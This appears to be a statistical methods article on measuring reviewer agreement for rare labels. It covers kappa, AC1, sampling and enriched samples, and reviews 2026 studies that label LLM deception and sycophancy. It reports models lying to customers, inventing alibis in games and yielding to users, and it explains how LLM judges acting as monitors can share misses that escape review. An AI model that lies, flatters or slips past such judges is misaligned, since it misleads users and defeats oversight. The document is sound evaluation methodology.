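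Two of the checks covered the model's summaries of 100 posts. The annotators judged whether each summary was factual (the post described the harm in the summary) and complete (the summary included the post's main harm). For each check, only one set of counts fits the three published figures.

| | Factual | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 92% | 93% |
| AC1 | 0.910 | 0.923 |
| Kappa | 0.292 | 0.190 |
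| Summaries each annotator rejected | 7 and 5 | 6 and 3 |
| Summaries both rejected | 2 | 1 |
| Agreement on rejections (positive agreement) | 0.33 | 0.22 |

Of the eight summaries that at least one annotator rejected as incomplete, the annotators agreed on only one. AC1 is higher for this check than for the factual one, although the annotators agreed less often on which summaries to reject.

How much this matters depends on what the labels are for. After discussing their disagreements, the annotators judged 96% of the summaries complete. The figure would have been 92% if they had rejected all eight, and 99% if they had rejected only the shared one. Most summaries are complete by any of these counts, but the labels would be a poor basis for studying which summaries leave out the main harm, or for training a model to catch them.

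In three other checks, of 8, 12 and 14 labels, one annotator accepted everything, so kappa was 0, while AC1 was 0.858, 0.680 and 0.835, respectively. An annotator who approved every item without looking would have produced the same figures. The main text does not always include the figures readers need to notice such problems. For the step that sorts posts into harm categories, it gives raw agreement of 71.7% and an AC1 of 0.645, but the kappa of 0.309 is in the appendix.

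In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) summarize human agreement with raw agreement, PABAK and AC1. They leave out kappa because, they say, it collapses on skewed labels. They studied LLM judges that compare two answers to the same question, one of them decorated with citations. The judges often preferred the decorated answer even when the content was equivalent. Telling them firmly to ignore citations fixed this but also made them declare ties when the plain answer was better. To separate wrong ties from right ones, the researchers had two annotators label which pairs differed in quality.

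| Set of answer pairs | Pairs | Raw agreement | PABAK | AC1 | Verdict shared by both annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, meant to be equivalent | 200 | 92% | 0.840 | 0.918 | Equivalent: 183 pairs |
| Slight quality gap | 100 | 96% | 0.920 | 0.958 | Plain answer better: 1 pair |
| Moderate quality gap | 100 | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | Plain answer better: 91 pairs |

AC1 doesn't measure agreement on non-equivalence separately, but it can be estimated from the counts in the last column. In the natural set, the annotators disagreed on 16 pairs and agreed on 184, of which they called 183 equivalent. If each disagreement was between "equivalent" and some other verdict, agreement on non-equivalence was 2/18, or 0.11. This matters little for Zhao, Wang and Chen, who mainly needed pairs that both annotators considered equivalent. Someone looking for non-equivalent pairs would have only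 one that both annotators recognized.

For the slight quality gap, agreement that the plain answer was better could be anywhere from 0.33 to 1, depending on whether the four disagreements concerned that verdict. An AC1 of 0.958 is consistent with any value in that range. The researchers sensibly base their interpretation on the count instead and treat these pairs as too close to call.

Their main claim rests on the moderate quality gap, where kappa would have worked. The annotators agreed on every pair, giving one verdict on 91 pairs and the other on the rest, so kappa would have been exactly 1.

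## Sampling enough positive cases

Every coefficient discussed so far is estimated from a sample, and when a behavior is rare, even a large sample may contain few flags. In the running example, reviewers A and B labeled 1,000 transcripts but flagged only 30 between them. The precision of the agreement estimate depends almost entirely on those 30 transcripts.

The standard error of kappa measures how far an estimate typically falls from the value that all the traffic would give. *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* (Gwet, 2020) gives a formula for its square, the variance, in which each transcript contributes separately. In the running example, a transcript flagged by both reviewers contributes about 625 units, one flagged by a single reviewer about 169, and one flagged by neither about 0.0001. The 970 unflagged transcripts together contribute about a thousandth of one percent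 of the variance.

### What a random sample contains

A random sample of 200 transcripts at 1% prevalence contains two true cases on average. Such a sample contains none 13% of the time (0.99^200) and exactly one 27% of the time. Researchers would need 299 transcripts for a 95% chance of including at least one true case.

With so few positive cases, a single transcript can change kappa substantially. Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens (2015), in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies*, cite a table of 100 subjects and two raters in which changing one data point lowers kappa from 1.0 to 0.66. These figures fit a sample in which both raters flagged the same two subjects, and one rater's flag was then removed from one of them. Bonett (2022), in *Statistical Inference for G-indices of Agreement*, gives a table in which two raters agree that 97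 items are in the common category and one is in the rare category, and disagree on two others, for a kappa of 0.49. Kappa would have been 0 if the agreed rare item had been a third disagreement of the same kind, and 0.80 if the raters had agreed that one of the two disputed items was rare.

A real study that Erdmann and colleagues discuss had the same weakness. Four physicians examined the chests of 24 patients for a sign, and their kappa was 0.50. All four found the sign in two patients, only one or two found it in six others, and none found it in the remaining 16. Without the two patients in whom all four found the sign, kappa would be 0.02.

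### Computing an interval

A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. A simple interval for positive agreement starts from the 30 transcripts that A or B flagged, including 10 that both flagged.

1. The Jaccard coefficient is 10/30, or 0.333.
2. Its standard error is the square root of 0.333 × 0.667 / 30, or 0.086.
3. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 0.165 to 0.502.
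4. Positive agreement is twice the Jaccard coefficient divided by one plus the Jaccard coefficient. Converting both ends gives 0.28 to 0.67.

The reviewers may therefore share anywhere from about a quarter to two thirds of their flags. The large-sample formula for kappa that Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt published in 1969 gives A and B a standard error of 0.098 and an interval from 0.30 to 0.68. For the pair who each flagged 500 of 1,000 transcripts, also with 98% raw agreement, the interval runs from 0.94 to 0.98. The interval for A and B is eleven times as wide because their label is rare.

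The bootstrap replaces the formula with resampling. Zapf and colleagues describe the standard version:

1. Draw transcripts from the sample at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original. Each transcript brings along the labels of all its reviewers.
2. Calculate the coefficient on the new sample.
3. Repeat many times (they used 1,000) and sort the results.
4. Take the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%.

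For three or more reviewers, much published work calculates kappa's standard error with a formula that Fleiss and colleagues derived in 1979 and that SPSS and an R package adopted. Gwet points out that the formula holds only if the reviewers agree no more than chance, so it can test whether kappa is zero but can't produce an interval around any other value. In his simulation, intervals that should have contained the true kappa 95% of the time did so 56% to 60% of the time, while his corrected formula reached 93% to 95%. For two reviewers and a yes-or-no label, the 1979 formula reduces to one divided by the square root of the number of transcripts, however few of them are flagged. In the running example, it gives a standard error of 0.032 instead of 0.098, and an interval of 0.43 to 0.55.

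Krippendorff's own bootstrap for alpha also performed badly. It resamples from the table of paired labels instead of whole transcripts, and holds expected disagreement fixed. When Zapf and colleagues simulated it with 100 items, its confidence intervals contained the true value only about 60% of the time, so they used the standard bootstrap for alpha as well. They also found that 18 of 52 articles reporting kappa or alpha in leading epidemiology journals gave no interval.

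### How intervals fail when flags are few

Suppose two reviewers label 200 transcripts, flag the same two, and agree on all the rest. Kappa is 1, and the large-sample formula gives a standard error of 0. If we bootstrap instead, about 13% of the resamples contain neither flagged transcript, so kappa is undefined, and the rest all give a kappa of 1. Both methods therefore give an interval from 1 to 1, even though the reviewers flagged only two transcripts. An exact calculation on those two gives a lower limit of about 0.27 for positive agreement. Vierkant warns in *A SAS Macro for Calculating Bootstrapped Confidence Intervals About a Kappa Coefficient* that the large-sample variance becomes unreliable as the sample shrinks or as kappa approaches 1, and perfect agreement on a rare label usually involves both.

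The usual minimum sample sizes don't protect against this because they specify the number of items, not the number of flags. Bonett cites simulations in which the large-sample interval for kappa needed at least 100 items and the bootstrap at least 35. A sample of 100 transcripts drawn like the running example would contain three with any flag. Zapf and colleagues found that the bootstrap performed well, but they did not simulate categories of very unequal size, so their results don't show whether it works when flags are rare.

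Erdmann and colleagues simulated rare categories, drawing 10,000 samples for each combination of sample size, prevalence, sensitivity and specificity. The table gives their standard errors of kappa for a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.99.

| Items | 1% prevalence | 10% prevalence | 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
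| 200 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The paper gives the same standard errors for two reviewers as for four, but the values are those expected for four. For example, with 100 balanced items and a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, two reviewers should have a standard error of about 0.06, but both tables list 0.04. Kappa estimates from two reviewers are therefore less precise than their table suggests. For 200 items at 1% prevalence, the large-sample formula gives a standard error of about 0.23 for two reviewers, while kappa itself is only 0.32.

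At 1% prevalence, increasing the sample from 30 items to 100 hardly narrows the spread of kappa estimates. About three in four samples of 30 contain no true case, and kappa for those samples tends to be close to zero or undefined. Adding items at first mostly produces more samples with a single true case, for which kappa can take almost any value.

### Planning the sample size

The R package kappaSize takes the usual approach to planning sample size. According to its manual, Rotondi's *Sample Size Estimation Functions for Studies of Interobserver Agreement*, the researcher enters the expected kappa, the lowest value the confidence interval should reach, and the prevalence, and the package returns the number of items. It prints a warning if the expected count in any cell of the agreement table is below five. If two reviewers agree on a flag for 1% of transcripts, as A and B do, the study needs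 500 transcripts for the expected count in the cell where both flag to reach five.

For a rare label, it is easier to plan the number of flagged transcripts first. If positive agreement is 0.50, for example, estimating it to within 0.10 either way takes about 108 transcripts flagged by at least one reviewer, whatever the flag rate. The flag rate determines how many transcripts reviewers must read to find those 108.

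| Flag rate of each reviewer | Transcripts with any flag | Transcripts to label |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 720 |
| 2% | 3% | 3,600 |
| 0.2% | 0.3% | 36,000 |

Published guidance can understate how many items a study needs when some categories are rare. Bujang and Baharum (2017), in *Guidelines of the minimum sample size requirements for Cohen's Kappa*, tabulate how many items a study needs to tell one value of kappa from another. With seven equally common categories, distinguishing 0.3 from 0.4 takes 272 items. If one category holds 94% of the items and the other six hold 1% each, it takes 2,547. Bujang and Baharum advise planning as if the categories were equally common and doubling the result if they are not. In this case that would give 544 items, about a fifth of the required number.

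The formula behind the tables fails when the kappa to be detected is high. For the same lopsided categories, it requires only seven items to distinguish a kappa of 0.9 from zero. More than 60% of samples that small would contain only the common category, so kappa would be undefined and could not be tested.

Researchers who know how often reviewers flag transcripts can calculate the sample size they need for a precise kappa. If reviewers keep flagging 2% of transcripts, a sample four times as large halves the standard error. AgreeStat's *Cohen's Kappa Paradoxes Make Sample Size Calculation Impossible* argues that no sample size can guarantee a precise kappa, because the largest possible standard error for two raters stays just above 0.31 however many subjects the study includes. Alpha behaves similarly. That worst case occurs when both reviewers flag one transcript, only one reviewer flags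 another, and neither flags the rest. This can happen in a sample of any size, but it becomes very unlikely as the sample grows. Researchers often don't know the flag rate before a study, and they can't tell from a pilot of 100 transcripts whether it is 0.2% or 2%. They can avoid guessing by drawing random transcripts until a fixed number have a flag.

AgreeStat suggests switching to a coefficient such as AC1, and Bonett recommends the G-index (PABAK) and provides sample-size formulas for it. Both are easier to estimate precisely. At 98% raw agreement, about 120 transcripts are enough to estimate PABAK to within 0.05. Only three or four of those transcripts would have any flag, so the study would measure raw agreement well but provide almost no information about agreement on deception.

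### Enriched samples

Few projects can have two people read 36,000 transcripts. Researchers can instead use an enriched sample, chosen to contain a higher share of suspected cases than ordinary traffic. They might find suspicious transcripts with a keyword search or a cheap LLM judge, or take transcripts from tests built to provoke the behavior.

The University at Buffalo's teaching note *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* recommends balancing positive and negative cases in a reliability study, because skewed labels lower kappa. Mild skew lowers it only slightly. At 90% agreement, kappa is 0.80 when the answers reviewers agree on split evenly between positive and negative, and 0.76 when one is 2.6 times as common as the other.

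Erdmann and colleagues consider balancing the sample a serious mistake, because the resulting kappa describes a population that doesn't exist. They object equally to samples of only hard cases and to samples split evenly among clear positives, clear negatives and hard cases. In their example, raters with a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.93 have a kappa of 0.50 in a sample where 10% have the condition. If 1% of the intended population has the condition, the same raters have a kappa of 0.10 there, so the study overstates kappa fivefold.

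Small differences in the share of positive cases also affect kappa. For raters with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 at 1% prevalence, Erdmann and colleagues calculate that one more percentage point of prevalence adds about 0.12 to kappa, while one more point of specificity adds 0.026 and one more point of sensitivity adds 0.003. The kappas from two studies with equally good reviewers could therefore easily differ more because of where the transcripts came from than because of anything the reviewers did.

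Enrichment also changes which cases the reviewers see. If a keyword search finds only the most blatant lies, reviewers will agree on them more often than on typical lies, which raises kappa further. Clean transcripts that the search picks up by mistake lower kappa, because they look suspicious and reviewers will wrongly flag them more often than typical clean transcripts. The size and even the direction of the net effect are therefore hard to guess from prevalence alone.

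Balancing the sample makes the agreement estimate more precise, but the estimate then describes the balanced sample rather than ordinary traffic. Researchers can keep the precision and still estimate agreement on ordinary traffic if they also label a random sample of the transcripts that the search for positive cases did not select, and weight each part by its share of traffic.

### A two-part sample

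In this illustrative example, a screen flags 1,000 of 100,000 transcripts as suspicious. Two reviewers label a random 200 of these (the screened-in part) and a random 200 of the other 99,000 (the screened-out part). They read the 400 transcripts in mixed order, without knowing which part each came from.

| | Screened in | Screened out |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts in the traffic | 1,000 | 99,000 |
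| Transcripts labeled | 200 | 200 |
| Both flag | 60 | 0 |
| Only A flags | 20 | 1 |
| Only B flags | 20 | 1 |
| Neither flags | 100 | 198 |
| Each labeled transcript stands for | 5 | 495 |

The last row is the number of transcripts in the traffic divided by the number labeled. Multiplying each count by its weight and adding the two parts gives an estimate for the whole traffic:

- Both flag: 60 × 5 + 0 × 495 = 300
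- Only A flags: 20 × 5 + 1 × 495 = 595, and the same for B
- Neither flags: 100 × 5 + 198 × 495 = 98,510

The four numbers add up to 100,000. Positive agreement is 2 × 300 / (895 + 895), or 0.34. If the reviewers placed their flags at random, about 8 would overlap, so kappa is (300 − 8) / (895 − 8), or 0.33.

| | Raw agreement | Positive agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened-in part only | 80% | 0.75 | 0.58 |
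| Both parts added without weights | 89.5% | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Both parts with weights | 98.8% | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Pooling the two parts without weights gives the highest of the three kappas. It is higher than the kappa in either part (about −0.01 in the screened-out part), but it describes a mixture of cases that exists only in the study.

Two transcripts lower positive agreement from 0.75 to 0.34. Both are lone flags from the screened-out part, where each lone flag represents 495 in the traffic, so together they account for 990 of the estimated 1,190 lone flags.

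The weighted estimate is also much less certain than it looks. Two lone flags in 200 are compatible with a true rate between about 0.1% and 3.6%. If everything else is treated as exact, positive agreement could then be between 0.14 and 0.65. The reviewers shared no flags in the sample from the screened-out part, but zero in 200 is compatible with a rate of up to about 1.5%. At that rate there would be about 1,470 shared flags in that traffic, nearly five times the estimated total.

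Standard software will understate this uncertainty if an analyst enters the weighted counts as though reviewers had labeled 100,000 transcripts. The simple interval for positive agreement would then run from 0.31 to 0.36. Bootstrapping each part separately is better, but it is still limited by the gaps in the sample. About 13% of resamples would contain neither of the two lone flags from the screened-out part, and in those resamples positive agreement would return to around 0.75. No resample would contain a shared flag from that part, because the original sample has none there.

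The remedy is to label more of the screened-out transcripts. If reviewers labeled 2,000 of them and flagged at the same rate, the range due to the lone flags alone would narrow to between 0.26 and 0.43. If the screen produces a score, researchers could save labor by splitting the screened-out transcripts into a moderately suspicious part and a large, plainly harmless one, and sampling the suspicious part more heavily. A lone flag in the suspicious part would then carry less weight.

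A team that will only ever send screened-in transcripts to reviewers can report 0.75 instead of the weighted figure, provided it says that the number applies only to those transcripts. Erdmann and colleagues describe a study that developed a method, for use in ordinary clinical practice, of judging whether a drug had caused a patient's adverse reaction, but measured agreement on 63 cases published in prestigious journals. They consider its kappa values meaningless for clinical practice, although the values may be sound for published cases. Similarly, agreement on transcripts from publicized AI incidents would not show how well reviewers agree on everyday ones.

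Erdmann and colleagues recommend avoiding kappa when each item has a trustworthy reference label. Researchers can then estimate sensitivity and specificity directly, and neither depends on how many positive cases the sample contains. Enrichment can still cause problems, because a reviewer's error rates on suspicious-looking transcripts can differ from those on ordinary traffic, so the two groups still need separate estimates and weights.

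### What a study has to publish

Readers can repeat the calculation above, or substitute another coefficient, if a study gives the following for each part of its sample:

- the four counts (both flag, only A, only B, neither);
- the number of transcripts in the traffic and the number labeled, whose ratio is the sampling fraction;
- how the screen selected transcripts, and whether the researchers chose at random within each part.

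The sampling fractions are the easiest item to leave out, but the result can depend heavily on them. Suppose the screen had marked 1,000 of 10,000 transcripts instead of 1,000 of 100,000, and the reviewers had assigned the same 400 labels. Each screened-out transcript in the sample would represent 45 transcripts instead of 495, and positive agreement in the traffic would be 0.67 instead of 0.34.

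## Agreement reported on deception and sycophancy labels

Five studies from 2026 report reviewer agreement on labels for deception, sycophancy or a closely related behavior. The reviewers each study relied on reached kappas between 0.63 and 0.94 on yes-or-no labels. These values are respectable, but every study created situations in which the behavior was common.

Three of the studies concern deception:

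- *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* presents KnownLieBench, a benchmark in which a customer-service agent knows that a customer is owed something, such as a refund, while its employer would prefer to refuse. An LLM judge labels whether the agent lied.
- Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, had models play the hidden-role game Among Us inside Minecraft. Two "imposters" must kill the other players without being found out, and reviewers labeled 23 kinds of deceptive act, such as pretending to work on a task or inventing an alibi.
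- Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026), in *CONSCIENTIA*, simulated a city in which some agents try to talk others into detours past billboards. LLM judges scored each traveling agent from 1 to 5 on how directly it pursued its goal and on its susceptibility to manipulation.

Two studies concern sycophancy. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked models for advice on personal conflicts in which the person asking was at fault, and counted a response as sycophantic if it did not suggest any fault. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, asked models questions about images, asserted a wrong answer, and labeled whether the model gave in.

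The table lists the main results. A dash means that the study gives a coefficient without raw agreement, or the reverse.

| Label | Reviewers | Items | How common | Raw agreement | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie (KnownLieBench) | GPT-5.1 and the consensus of two people | 60 dialogues from all eight service domains | Roughly 30% (inferred) | 92.8% | Kappa 0.815 |
| Deceptive acts (Ahn and colleagues) | Two authors | Imposters' steps in logs of up to 48 games | Common by design | – | Kappa 0.792 |
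| Same | Qwen3.6-27B and a person | 48 games | Common by design | – | Kappa 0.709 |
| Goal-directedness (Sinha and colleagues) | Three LLM judges | 200 trajectories, from a sample stratified by outcome | Not a yes-or-no label | – | Alpha 0.648 |
| Susceptibility to manipulation (same) | Same | Same | At least 70.7% of agents passed a billboard | – | Alpha 0.204 |
| Sycophantic advice (Jain and colleagues) | GPT-4o and the majority of three people | 300 responses, stratified | About half | 81.5% | Kappa 0.63 |
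| Same | Pairs of people | Same | About half | 75.2% | – |
| Sycophantic answer (Islam and colleagues) | Three authors | 200 random test items | About 30% (inferred) | 93.5–94.5% | Fleiss' kappa 0.87 |
| Sycophantic reasoning (same) | Three authors | Same | About a third | 93–96% | Fleiss' kappa 0.87 |
| Where the reasoning first gave in (same) | Pairs of authors | 60–67 items that both had flagged | All flagged | 55–62% | Kappa 0.35–0.46 |

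### How common the behavior was

The shares marked "inferred" are calculated from raw agreement and kappa. When two reviewers flag at similar rates, these two figures determine chance agreement, which gives the average flag rate. The calculation is rough for KnownLieBench. Five candidate judges labeled the same 60 dialogues, and their published figures imply that the less common label (presumably "lie") made up between 27% and 36% of the labels.

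Islam and colleagues' study reports enough to recover almost all the counts for sycophantic reasoning. Reviewers categorized where the reasoning became sycophantic only for items that both had flagged, so the number of categorized items equals the number of shared flags.

| Pair of authors | Both flag | Only one flags | Neither flags | Positive agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 60 | 12 | 128 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
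| 1 and 3 | 61 | 14 | 125 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 2 and 3 | 67 | 8 | 125 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

These authors flagged mostly the same items, with positive agreement of at least 0.90, whereas the judges in SWE-Misbehavior shared almost no flags with the human majority on the two rarest labels. The sample of 200 items, about 70 of them flagged, was also large enough for a reasonably precise estimate. The 95% bootstrap interval for the 0.86 runs from 0.79 to 0.93.

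Jain and colleagues found sycophantic advice in 30% to 73% of responses, depending on the model, even when the model knew nothing about the user. Their judge agreed with the human majority 81.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.63, which implies chance agreement of about 50%. Rarity therefore did not lower this kappa, and the 18.5% disagreement is enough to explain it.

Deception was also frequent in the Among Us games. One annotator recorded an average of 63 deceptive acts per game, and the other recorded 94 using a finer set of categories. Ahn and colleagues calculated kappa by treating every combination of a game step and one of the 23 acts as a separate yes-or-no label. Most of these labels are "no" because an imposter, though it deceives often, does not commit most of the 23 acts at any given step. The two kappas for these games, 0.792 between the annotators and 0.709 between the LLM judge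 and a person, are therefore the only ones in the table calculated from sparse labels.

This kappa pools the labels for all 23 acts, so a frequent act such as faking a task can dominate it, and it does not show how well the annotators agreed on rare acts such as sacrificing a teammate. It is also unclear how many games the kappa covers, because the paper attributes it to 48 games but elsewhere says that the second annotator's labels were available for only ten.

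### Agreement on finer and vaguer labels

Agreement depended heavily on what was being scored. In CONSCIENTIA, the same three judges scored the same 200 trajectories, and alpha was 0.648 for goal-directedness and 0.204 for susceptibility to manipulation. Alpha here gives partial credit for nearby scores, so small differences, such as a 3 versus a 4, do not by themselves explain the low value.

The prevalence paradox probably doesn't explain the 0.204. Even in the simulation's safest generation of agents, 70.7% passed a billboard, and the researchers sampled trajectories from each of the four possible outcomes (destination reached or not, billboard avoided or not). Sinha and colleagues attribute the low value to the difficulty of telling an innocent detour from a successful manipulation. The scale's wording may also have contributed. The paper calls the scale "manipulation susceptibility"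 but defines it as how well an agent *resists* distraction. If the judges' instructions had the same contradiction, one judge could have given a gullible agent a 5 and another a 1.

The score also measures whether an agent was led astray, not whether another agent deceived it, so the 0.204 is weak evidence of how well LLM judges agree on deception. No person labeled the trajectories, which Sinha and colleagues considered too long and complex for human annotation at scale. They use the judges' scores only as qualitative signals. The simulator does record whether each agent passed a billboard, which could serve as a partial check on the susceptibility scores.

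Sycophancy labels show a similar drop. Islam and colleagues' reviewers agreed on whether the reasoning was sycophantic, but much less on where the sycophancy first appeared. They chose from five options, including misreading the image, a faulty derivation, and acknowledging the user's belief. Kappa was 0.35 to 0.46 between pairs of authors and 0.28 to 0.48 between the authors and the LLM judges. The researchers conclude that the task is hard for everyone and treat results based on this label as exploratory. The label would be even harder to validate for a rare behavior. If two reviewers flagged the same 1% of transcripts, they would have to read 6,000 to get 60 where they could compare their choices.

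One KnownLieBench label did worse. The benchmark's judge extracts twelve facts from each dialogue, including whether the agent used explicit pressure or urgency. In early validation, the judge's answers about pressure or urgency differed from the human labels in about a third of cases, so the researchers removed that fact from the verdicts. This was sensible, but such decisions also mean that published labels tend to be the ones with good agreement.

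### Judges compared with people

LLM judges often seem to agree with people as well as people agree with one another, but whether they do depends on which human labels they are compared with.

In Jain and colleagues' study, GPT-4o agreed with the human majority on 81.5% of responses, while the people agreed with each other on 75.2%. A majority vote is steadier than any one person's label, so these figures do not measure the same thing. If 75.2% is the average over pairs of reviewers, it fixes how often the three were unanimous:

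1. As in Fleiss' calculation, a unanimous response contributes 1 to the average and a two-to-one split contributes 1/3.
2. If *u* is the share of unanimous responses, then u + (1 − u)/3 = 0.752, which gives u = 0.63.
3. The reviewers therefore split two to one on about 37% of responses, or about 112 of the 300.

An individual reviewer matched the majority, which includes their own vote, on 0.63 + 0.37 × 2/3 = 88% of responses, compared with 81.5% for the judge. The judge's agreement with an average individual reviewer could be between 69% and 81%, depending on how often it sided with the majority on the split responses. That range contains the 75.2% agreement between human reviewers, so the published figures are not enough to tell whether the judge or another person agrees more with a human reviewer.

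Reviewers were bound to disagree about some of the advice. One response told the user that they "weren't objectively 'wrong'" but had missed a social cue. The judge decided that this suggested fault and so was not sycophantic, but a reviewer could reasonably have disagreed.

In a like-for-like comparison by Islam and colleagues, pairs of authors had kappas of 0.86 to 0.87 on sycophantic answers, and each author's kappa with the LLM judges' final label was 0.90 to 0.93. The judges therefore agreed with each author slightly better than the authors agreed with each other. Two judges set the final label, and a third is called when they disagree, so the label has some of the stability of a majority vote.

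For KnownLieBench, the researchers split the 60 dialogues evenly into a development set and a held-out set, and wrote the final grading prompt before anyone labeled the held-out set. They decided in advance that a judge needed a kappa of at least 0.70 on both sets, and that no more than 15% of its "lie" labels on either set could disagree with the human consensus.

| Judge | Kappa, development set | Kappa, held-out set | Share of "lie" labels rejected | Passed |
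|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.799 | 0.831 | 9.3% | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.841 | 0.923 | 2.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.638 | 1.000 | 2.6% | No |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.601 | 0.974 | 0.0% | No |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.581 | 0.858 | 11.0% | No |

Gemini's kappa was 0.64 on the 30 development dialogues and 1.00 on the 30 held-out dialogues. DeepSeek's rose by a similar amount, and all five judges did better on the held-out set, so the development set was probably harder. With samples this small, whether a judge meets a 0.70 threshold can depend on which dialogues are sampled.

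Two judges that passed could still measure different rates of lying. The researchers had the other judges regrade stored dialogues from three models and compared the results with GPT-5.1's. Claude Haiku, which passed, differed from GPT-5.1 by an average of 6.8 percentage points in the rate of lying, while Gemini, which failed, differed by 3.4. The paper describes the two judges that passed as relatively close overall. This is true for measures such as how often lies succeeded, but not for how often the agent lied. All the judges agreed that models lie more when instructed to than when they only have an incentive.

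### The people who set the standard

The human reviewers were often the researchers themselves. Three authors labeled Islam and colleagues' items, all five authors helped label Jain and colleagues' responses, and the two people who labeled the Among Us games were the main developers of the game environment. Artstein and Poesio's warning about experts who already know what the research is looking for applies to all three studies.

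Ahn and colleagues argue that only people who know the game's mechanics can reliably connect events in the logs to particular acts of deception. They also tested how much their categories depended on insiders having devised them. A doctoral student who was not an author and had not seen the categories read five games and devised 16 categories independently. Of the authors' 23 acts, 8 had an exact counterpart in the student's scheme, 7 appeared as part of a broader category, 4 overlapped partly and 4 were missing. The missing acts were among the rarest in the games. This is good evidence that an outsider notices the same main kinds of deception, but it does not show that an outsider using the authors' definitions would label the same steps. Testing that would require a kappa between the student and the authors.

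The two authors also devised their schemes separately, one with 23 types and the other with 28, and merged them afterward by fixed rules. Their kappa of 0.792 is high for people who started without a shared codebook. A new pair of reviewers could agree more, because they would have the finished codebook, or less, because they would not have spent months building the game.

A judge's agreement with the human labels also changed with the model being judged. GPT-5.4 had a kappa of 0.609 on games played by GPT-4.1-mini, but 0.315 on games played by Qwen3.6-27B. The kappa for Qwen3.6-27B as a judge, the one the researchers chose, fell from 0.709 to 0.623. The human annotators agreed with each other slightly more on the Qwen games (0.827) than on the others, so unclear human labels do not explain the drop. However, the figures for Qwen's games come from only two games.

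### Misses that both reviewers share

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, treat disagreement between two LLM judges as a warning that a label is unreliable. Their benchmark, EduFrameTrap, tests whether an AI tutor keeps correcting a student who pushes back. The student may cite lecture notes, use impressive but irrelevant jargon, or ask not to be told they are wrong. Judges label the tutor's next reply as a pass or as one of several kinds of sycophancy. Kasneci and Kasneci expect disagreement because, they argue, a warm, hedged correction can look very similar to a warm reply that gives in to the student. They therefore combine the judges' labels with human adjudication.

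Disagreement between the judges can help identify mislabeled replies, but not sycophantic replies that both judges pass. In an illustrative set of 1,000 replies, 300 are sycophantic and each judge catches 80% of them. The table shows how the judges label those 300 if their errors are independent, and if half of each judge's misses are also missed by the other.

| | Independent misses | Half of misses shared |
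|---|---|---|
| Both judges flag | 192 | 210 |
| Judges disagree | 96 | 60 |
| Both judges pass | 12 | 30 |

Each judge is equally accurate in both columns. When the judges share more of their misses, they disagree less, which looks like an improvement, but the number of hidden misses rises from 12 to 30. People who reviewed only the disagreements would find none of the 30.

Islam and colleagues' study includes data on responses that two judges agreed to label "no". The third judge, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, normally votes only when the other two disagree, but the researchers also had it label all single-turn responses from four models. It flagged 70% of GPT-5.4-mini's responses as sycophantic in their reasoning, while 44% received a final "yes". Any response flagged by Gemini and at least one other judge receives a final "yes", so if both percentages cover the same responses, Gemini must have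 been the only judge to flag at least 26% of them. If Gemini had only broken ties, it would not have seen those responses, because the other two judges agreed on "no".

Islam and colleagues regard Gemini as an erratic judge, and the human labels support them. The final label differed from the human majority on only 6 of 200 items for reasoning and 5 for answers. This is also evidence about the agreed "no" labels, because the 200 items were a random sample of all test items. If the researchers had labeled only the disputed items, the study would have had no evidence on whether Gemini or the other two judges were right about the rest.

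Malformed output can also be wrongly recorded as a "no". Claude Haiku sometimes returned malformed text when it regraded KnownLieBench dialogues, and the software recorded those cases as "no lie". Excluding them reduced the average difference between the lying rates measured by Haiku and GPT-5.1 from 6.8 to 5.4 points. For a rare behavior, such defaults would barely affect raw agreement, because the other reviewer nearly always answers "no" too.

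### Applying the figures to live traffic

Nearly all the coefficients in the table come from samples in which the behavior was common, and none of them should be quoted for ordinary traffic. How much they would change there depends on why the reviewers disagreed. The next table shows what kappa would be at a prevalence of 1% for authors 1 and 2 in Islam and colleagues' study, who both flagged the same 60 items and disagreed on 12. The calculation assumes that their 60 shared flags are correct and that both reviewers make the same kinds of errors at the same rates as in the study, independently of each other.

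| What the 12 disagreements were | Sensitivity | Specificity | Kappa at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All missed cases | 92% | 100% | 0.92 |
| Half missed cases, half false flags | 95% | 98% | 0.28 |
| All false flags | 100% | 96% | 0.18 |

The published kappa of 0.86 is compatible with all three rows. A few false flags among 140 clean items have little effect when a third of the sample is sycophantic, but at the same rate, false flags would outnumber true cases in ordinary traffic. Settling the 12 disputed items and reporting how many were false flags could narrow the range.

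In KnownLieBench's honest control, which resembles ordinary traffic more closely, the agent has no incentive to deceive and is told to resolve the request according to policy. The judge, GPT-5.1, flagged lies in at most 2.1% of these dialogues for each of the 16 models reported. Across all 16, the reported rates imply about 20 flagged dialogues out of roughly 3,000. Even if all 20 were mistakes, the judge's false positive rate would be about 0.7%.

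Its error rate on the 60 validation dialogues seems to have been higher. If about 30% of its labels there were "lie" and the human consensus rejected 9.3% of those, it wrongly flagged about 4% of the honest dialogues. The sample included dialogues in which an agent was under pressure to refuse, or correctly refused a customer who was not entitled to anything, and these are easier to mistake for lies. The 4% is only one or two dialogues per grading run, but it fits the expectation that clean transcripts from a test look more suspicious than ordinary ones.

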